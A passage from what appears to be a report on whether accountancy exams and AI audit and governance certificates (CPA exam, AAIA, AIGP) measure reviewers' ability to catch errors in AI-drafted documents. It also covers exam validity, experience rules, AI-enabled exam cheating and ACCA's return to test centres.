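Simulation can probably replace much of the routine work that taught beginners to find known kinds of error. It is better than that work in one respect, because trainees find out the same day what they missed. A trainer can also show them more unusual leases in a week than they might otherwise see in a year. The benefits of well-designed lessons can last, too. Trattner cites studies in which school lessons and a podcast on judging claims about medical treatments still helped people a year later.

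Designed exercises are less likely than routine work to teach people what normal documents look like. Exercises that contain an error on every other page give trainees a false idea of how often errors occur. Adding hundreds of ordinary invoices would correct this but bring back much of the tedium and cost that firms wanted to avoid. Trainees given an exercise on revenue also know what to look for, which they wouldn't with a real file. Gan and Gan conclude that firms would have to assess task by task whether designed exercises reproduce the range of cases in routine work.

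The ICAS study found that judgement also develops through contact with clients. An associate who has checked 200 simulated refund clauses should spot the next one quickly. But unless she has seen a few real clients give confident explanations that turned out to be wrong, she may still believe a sales director who says nobody ever uses the clause. Firms could therefore use simulation before a trainee's first live engagement and for rare events afterwards, but they should keep some unaided work on real clients' files.

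## What professional qualifications and certificates test

An accountancy qualification shows that somebody knows accounting, and a certificate in AI audit shows that they know how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Neither is strong evidence that the holder would find an error in a document an AI system has processed. The American licensing exam for accountants comes closest to testing this, because half the marks in its auditing section are for working through realistic cases. The awarding bodies rely on work experience to teach what the exams don't test, but AI is changing the work people do while they gain that experience.

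### The American licensing exam

Certified public accountants (CPAs) in the United States must pass the CPA exam to qualify. The AICPA and NASBA, the association of the state boards that license accountants, launched a redesigned version in January 2024. According to *The new CPA Exam, two years in* (McDonough, 2026), candidates take three compulsory four-hour sections, on auditing, financial reporting, and tax and regulation. They choose a fourth from business analysis, information systems and tax planning.

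Each section mixes multiple-choice questions with simulations. In a simulation, the candidate must handle a work scenario as a practising accountant would, often with documents, messages and data. The auditing section has 78 multiple-choice questions and seven simulations, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Learn what to study for the CPA Exam* (2025), and each type counts for half the score.

A simulation could easily include an invoice that contradicts the shipping record, and noticing the contradiction would show real checking skill. But candidates get one overall score, so they can miss it and make up the marks elsewhere. If all seven simulations counted equally, one that depended on spotting an error would be worth about 7% of the section. Candidates also expect problems because they know they are in an exam. Deciding whether to approve a finished, confidently worded work paper drafted by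 an AI agent is a different test, because agreeing is the easiest thing to do.

The information systems section covers IT audit and data management, so it would be a natural place for questions about AI. But it is optional, and McDonough points out that the licence is the same whichever fourth section candidates choose. It also has the fewest simulations (six), and they count for only 40% of the score.

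AI seems to have had little effect on the CPA exam syllabus so far. *The CPA Exam blueprint*, by Becker, a company that sells exam courses, lists the changes for 2026, and none of them is about AI. The auditing changes cover topics such as company-wide controls and confirmations from outside parties, and several others deal with a new tax law.

The exam keeps up with changes in the law more easily than with changes in working practice. Changes in accounting standards and tax law become testable on a fixed timetable, usually at least six months after they are issued or take effect. For example, the first provisions of a tax act signed in July 2025 became testable in July 2026. A new way of doing audits has no effective date on which to base such a timetable. The exam's content depends on a "practice analysis", research into what newly licensed accountants need to know and do. The final report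 on the current exam, AICPA's *Maintaining the Relevance of the Uniform CPA Examination* (2023), came out the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can hardly reflect how firms use AI agents today.

The AICPA is again researching the skills of early-career accountants. AICPA & CIMA's *Building a profession-ready CPA workforce* (2026) lists nine skills that employers and practitioners consider critical. One is "AI and technology judgment", which means using AI with professional scepticism and appropriate review. Another is critical thinking, which includes identifying missing information and questioning results, and is arguably closer to a reviewer's daily work.

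The AICPA plans to publish a draft framework in early 2027 describing the behaviour that demonstrates each skill. Its usefulness to examiners will depend on how specific it is. They could test whether someone "finds a missing approval that the software overlooked", but would struggle to test whether someone "has a sceptical mindset".

### Certificates in AI audit and AI governance

Two newer certificates are about AI itself. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, introduced Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in 2025 and called it the first advanced AI certificate designed for experienced auditors. The IAPP, a professional body that started in data privacy, awards the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional credential (AIGP). According to Training Camp's *What is AIGP*, the first AIGP exam was held in April 2024 and the credential has no prerequisites. Check Point's *ISACA AAIA* and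 Open Exam Prep's *200+ Free AIGP Practice Questions*, both exam-preparation pages, give the exam formats.

| | CPA exam, auditing section | AAIA | AIGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | Varies by state | ISACA's main IT audit qualification, or another recognised one plus an IT audit or advisory role | None |
| Questions | 78 multiple-choice and 7 simulations | 90 multiple-choice | 100 |
| Time | 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.75 hours |
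| Pass mark | 75 on a scale of 0–99 | 450 on a scale of 200–800 | 300 on a scale that ends at 500 |
| Main subjects | Evidence (30–40%), risk and planning (25–35%), ethics and general principles (15–25%), conclusions and reports (10–20%) | AI operations (46%), AI governance and risk (33%), auditing tools and techniques (21%) | How AI systems work, AI law, risk and governance |

ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives weights that work out to about 41 questions on AI operations, 30 on governance and risk, and 19 on auditing tools and techniques. Supervising an AI system's outputs, impacts and decisions is one of seven topics under AI operations, so it would get about six questions if ISACA divides them evenly. ISACA also lists 23 tasks that the exam covers. Twenty-one begin with "evaluate", but candidates mostly evaluate policies, programmes and controls.

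Knowing how to govern a system is different from catching its mistakes. In *TRACE*, an AI agent accepted a $45,000 invoice because its written procedure was out of date. An AAIA holder should know that the company needs someone responsible for keeping that procedure up to date. That knowledge might have prevented the error, but it wouldn't help a reviewer notice the words "approval pending" on the order. The exam also allows an average of only 100 seconds per question, hardly enough time to read an order, an invoice and a policy.

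The AIGP is further from document work. IAPP's *AIGP* says the credential demonstrates "competency in AI development" and the ability to deploy AI ethically. That is a strong claim, since anyone may take the exam and IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) generally recommends at least 30 hours of study. Somebody could earn the credential without ever reading a bank statement. The IAPP and ISACA both charge for their exams, so they have an interest in describing the certificates favorably.

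Organisations still need people who know about governance. Even a firm with excellent reviewers will miss errors if it never samples the invoices that pass without review, and an AAIA holder should be well placed to notice this. However, the certificate does not prove that its holder can do the reviewing.

A company can also have its system for managing AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that the AIGP exam covers. ISO/IEC 42006 deals with the competence of the bodies that award this certification. These bodies judge how the company manages its AI systems, so a bank could be certified even if its anti-money-laundering analysts close alerts without reading the statements.

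ISACA already tests practical performance in cybersecurity, where its certificate for analysts includes 13 "performance-based labs" (ISACA, 2025). In a similar lab, AI auditors could use a client's records to find what is wrong with an AI-drafted work paper.

### Keeping a certificate

According to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*, holders of the AAIA certificate must complete at least ten hours of AI training a year and 30 over three years. They must also keep the qualification that made them eligible, pay a small annual fee and follow a code of ethics. ISACA checks the training hours of randomly selected holders, who can use a certificate of completion or an attendance list as proof. Holders don't have to take another exam or check any documents, so an auditor whose checking skill has faded can keep the certificate by attending courses.

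ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* also gives people up to five years after passing to apply. The AI training requirement starts only in the year after they are certified, so somebody who passed in 2026 could be certified in 2031 without having had to study AI in between. They would need to have kept their original qualification active, but the AI systems they had learned about would probably be long out of use.

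The exams also change gradually. IAPP typically replaces about 10–15% of each version of its exams every year, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. That is reasonable for principles of governance, which change slowly, but wouldn't be enough for questions about the errors current systems make.

### What would show that a certificate is valid

An exam is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A firm choosing reviewers wants to conclude that people who pass will find more errors than people who fail.

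The evidence for the CPA exam is more basic. It indicates that the questions match the syllabus and, through the practice analysis, that the syllabus matches the work. A review board provides an independent check by reporting every year on whether state boards can rely on the exam for licensing (NASBA, *Report of the CPA Examination Review Board*, 2024). For its previous report, the board compared exam questions with the syllabus, interviewed the exam team and reviewed security (NASBA, 2023). This evidence is valuable, but it can't show how many errors a newly licensed accountant would find in an AI-drafted work paper.

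To find out whether exam scores predict checking skill, researchers could ask a few hundred candidates to review documents soon after the exam, before they knew their results. The documents would come with an AI system's output, including seeded errors. Researchers would then correlate exam scores with how well candidates distinguished faulty output from correct output. A correlation of 0 would mean that exam scores don't predict checking skill at all, and 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly.

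About half of candidates pass the auditing section (48% in 2025). If exactly half pass, and if both exam scores and checking skill follow a bell curve, the share of successful candidates who are better than the median candidate at checking is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and arcsin is in radians.

| Correlation | Better than the median at checking, among those who pass | Among those who fail |
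|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 20% |

Even if exam scores had a correlation of 0.6 with checking skill, which would be impressive for an exam, three in ten successful candidates would be below the median at checking, so a firm would still have to test its own reviewers.

Firms can't easily do this research with their own qualified staff, because those people have all passed and their scores are closer together, which makes the correlation look weaker. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.6 among all candidates would appear as about 0.41 among those who passed. The study also needs to be fairly large. With 200 people, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be consistent with a true one from about 0.17 to 0.42.

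AAIA candidates must already have a professional qualification, so they would probably do better at checking than the general public even if studying for the AAIA had taught them nothing. Researchers should therefore compare them with people who have the same earlier qualification but no AAIA, and preferably test both groups before the first group starts studying. Otherwise, better results among AAIA holders might only reflect that keener auditors are more likely to take it.

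The primary care doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment were qualified, yet they missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages. A medical qualification therefore doesn't guarantee good checking, though it may still help, since people without medical training might have caught even fewer errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programming skill was associated with better oversight of an AI agent, but experience with agents was not. If the same is true of auditing, a demanding accounting exam may predict checking skill better than an exam about AI.

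An exam board could also test checking directly, but a short test wouldn't be very accurate. Suppose one simulation contains three planted errors. A candidate who normally finds 90% of errors would find all three 73% of the time, and one who normally finds 60% would do so 22% of the time. Twenty errors would separate these candidates much better. But if the errors were spread thinly through complete contracts, as they are in real work, reading them could take two days. The whole CPA exam takes 16 hours. Awarding bodies therefore have a practical reason to rely on experience as well as exams.

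### Relying on experience

ISACA would answer doubts about a multiple-choice exam by saying that AAIA candidates have already learned to audit. ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* says the certificate is for professionals who already understand the auditing process well and want to know how AI is changing it. The simplest way to become eligible is to hold ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor qualification (CISA). According to Peters (2025), in *How to maintain your CISA certification*, CISA requires a 150-question exam and at least five years' experience.

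Somebody with one or two years' experience could, in principle, meet this requirement and hold a certificate intended for experienced auditors. Open Exam Prep's *After the Exam and Next Steps* (2026) explains that education and other substitutes can replace up to three of the five years of experience. ISACA also accepts American CPAs, chartered accountants from ICAEW and members of many other bodies if they work in IT audit or advice. An American with a master's degree can become a CPA after one year of work.

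ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* describes similar requirements for its newer certificate in AI risk. Candidates need experience in IT risk or advisory work and one of 25 other certificates.

CPA rules are also starting to rely more on experience. McDonough explains that candidates with a bachelor's degree used to need 30 extra credits of study and one year of work. In 2025 the AICPA and NASBA added a route that replaces the extra study with a second year of work. Hagy (2026) reports in *States overhaul 150-hour rule* that only a few states had yet to change their rules by June 2026.

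A second year of work could be a good substitute for more lectures, but its value depends on what people do in it. Suppose a junior used to spend half of a 1,600-hour year, or 800 hours, tracing amounts to documents by hand. If AI leaves only 5% of the junior's time for this, two years would provide 160 hours of practice, a fifth of what one year used to provide.

The awarding bodies AICPA & CIMA say that automation and AI are reshaping many of the tasks through which new accountants gained experience and judgement. Journal of Accountancy's *Why academics should care about AICPA's Profession Ready Initiative* also says that software increasingly does the manual work that trained juniors on the job, and asks how they will now acquire their skills.

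At some firms, the second year may be worth more than it used to be, as supporters of upgrading would argue, because juniors spend it reviewing work and meeting clients. But a rule that counts years treats a junior who questioned every AI-drafted work paper the same as one who approved them all.

State boards could require a record of what candidates did as well as how long they worked. For example, a candidate might have to complete 20 work papers without AI, across subjects such as revenue, leases and money owed by customers, each signed by a supervisor. Supervisors may sign too easily, especially if they want the junior licensed before the busy season, so the boards would have to inspect some of the papers. Small practices might also find it hard to provide work in every subject. Even so, the record would show whether candidates had ever done the work they were about to supervise.

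### Cheating with AI and the return to test centres

What an exam tests matters little if candidates can have an AI system answer the questions for them. ACCA, which has more than 500,000 students worldwide, introduced remote exams during the pandemic and has mostly abolished them. ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* says that students must take its scheduled exams at a centre from March 2026 unless their country has no centre. ACCA stopped selling vouchers for most other remote exams on 4 November 2025, although students could still use those they had bought.

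ACCA's own page gives evolving technology as the reason and doesn't mention AI. But its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that the sophistication of cheating systems was "outpacing" the safeguards, according to The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns*. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), the rise of AI tools had brought the problem to what ACCA called a "tipping point". The firm also says students with medical needs may still take exams remotely, but ACCA says it will support them at its centres.

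The change has been hard on some students. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports that Northern Ireland has only one exam centre, that Devon and Cornwall have none, and that one student faced a 280-mile round trip. Some students thought cheating had been common, and others planned to watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026.

Pass rates are unlikely to show how much cheating there was. ACCA says the vast majority of students already took their exams at centres. If one candidate in ten had sat the exam remotely, and a fifth of those had passed only by cheating, stopping the cheating would lower the overall pass rate by two percentage points, and a slightly harder paper could lower it by as much. Comparing the same students' results at home and at a centre would be more informative.

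Americans also take the CPA exam at test centres (AICPA & CIMA, *CPA Exam UI Changes*, 2026). By contrast, ISACA lets people take its AI audit exam at home under remote supervision, except in India, mainland China and Hong Kong. It says it has zero tolerance for cheating and may cancel scores or withdraw certificates. But a candidate can easily give a multiple-choice question to a hidden AI system, and a certificate in auditing AI loses much of its value if employers suspect that the holder used AI to pass.

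Test centres make sure that candidates' answers are their own. This is useful when testing future reviewers, who may have to recognise errors without help. But reviewers will also work with AI, and an exam without it can't show whether they would defer to it. A centre could test both on its own computers, isolated from the internet. Candidates would first check some documents alone, then check equally difficult ones while viewing an AI system's output that contains some errors. A candidate who did badly only with the output would be showing automation bias.

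The AICPA will move the CPA exam to new software in July 2027, partly to make the exam easier to adapt as testing needs change. ACCA also plans to overhaul its qualification in 2027, according to *ACCA Remote Exams Scrapped 2026* by Eduyush, a company that sells ACCA courses. Both bodies could first try such a test as unscored questions, which the CPA exam already uses to try out new material. That would give examiners data on how candidates handle AI errors before anyone's licence depended on the results.
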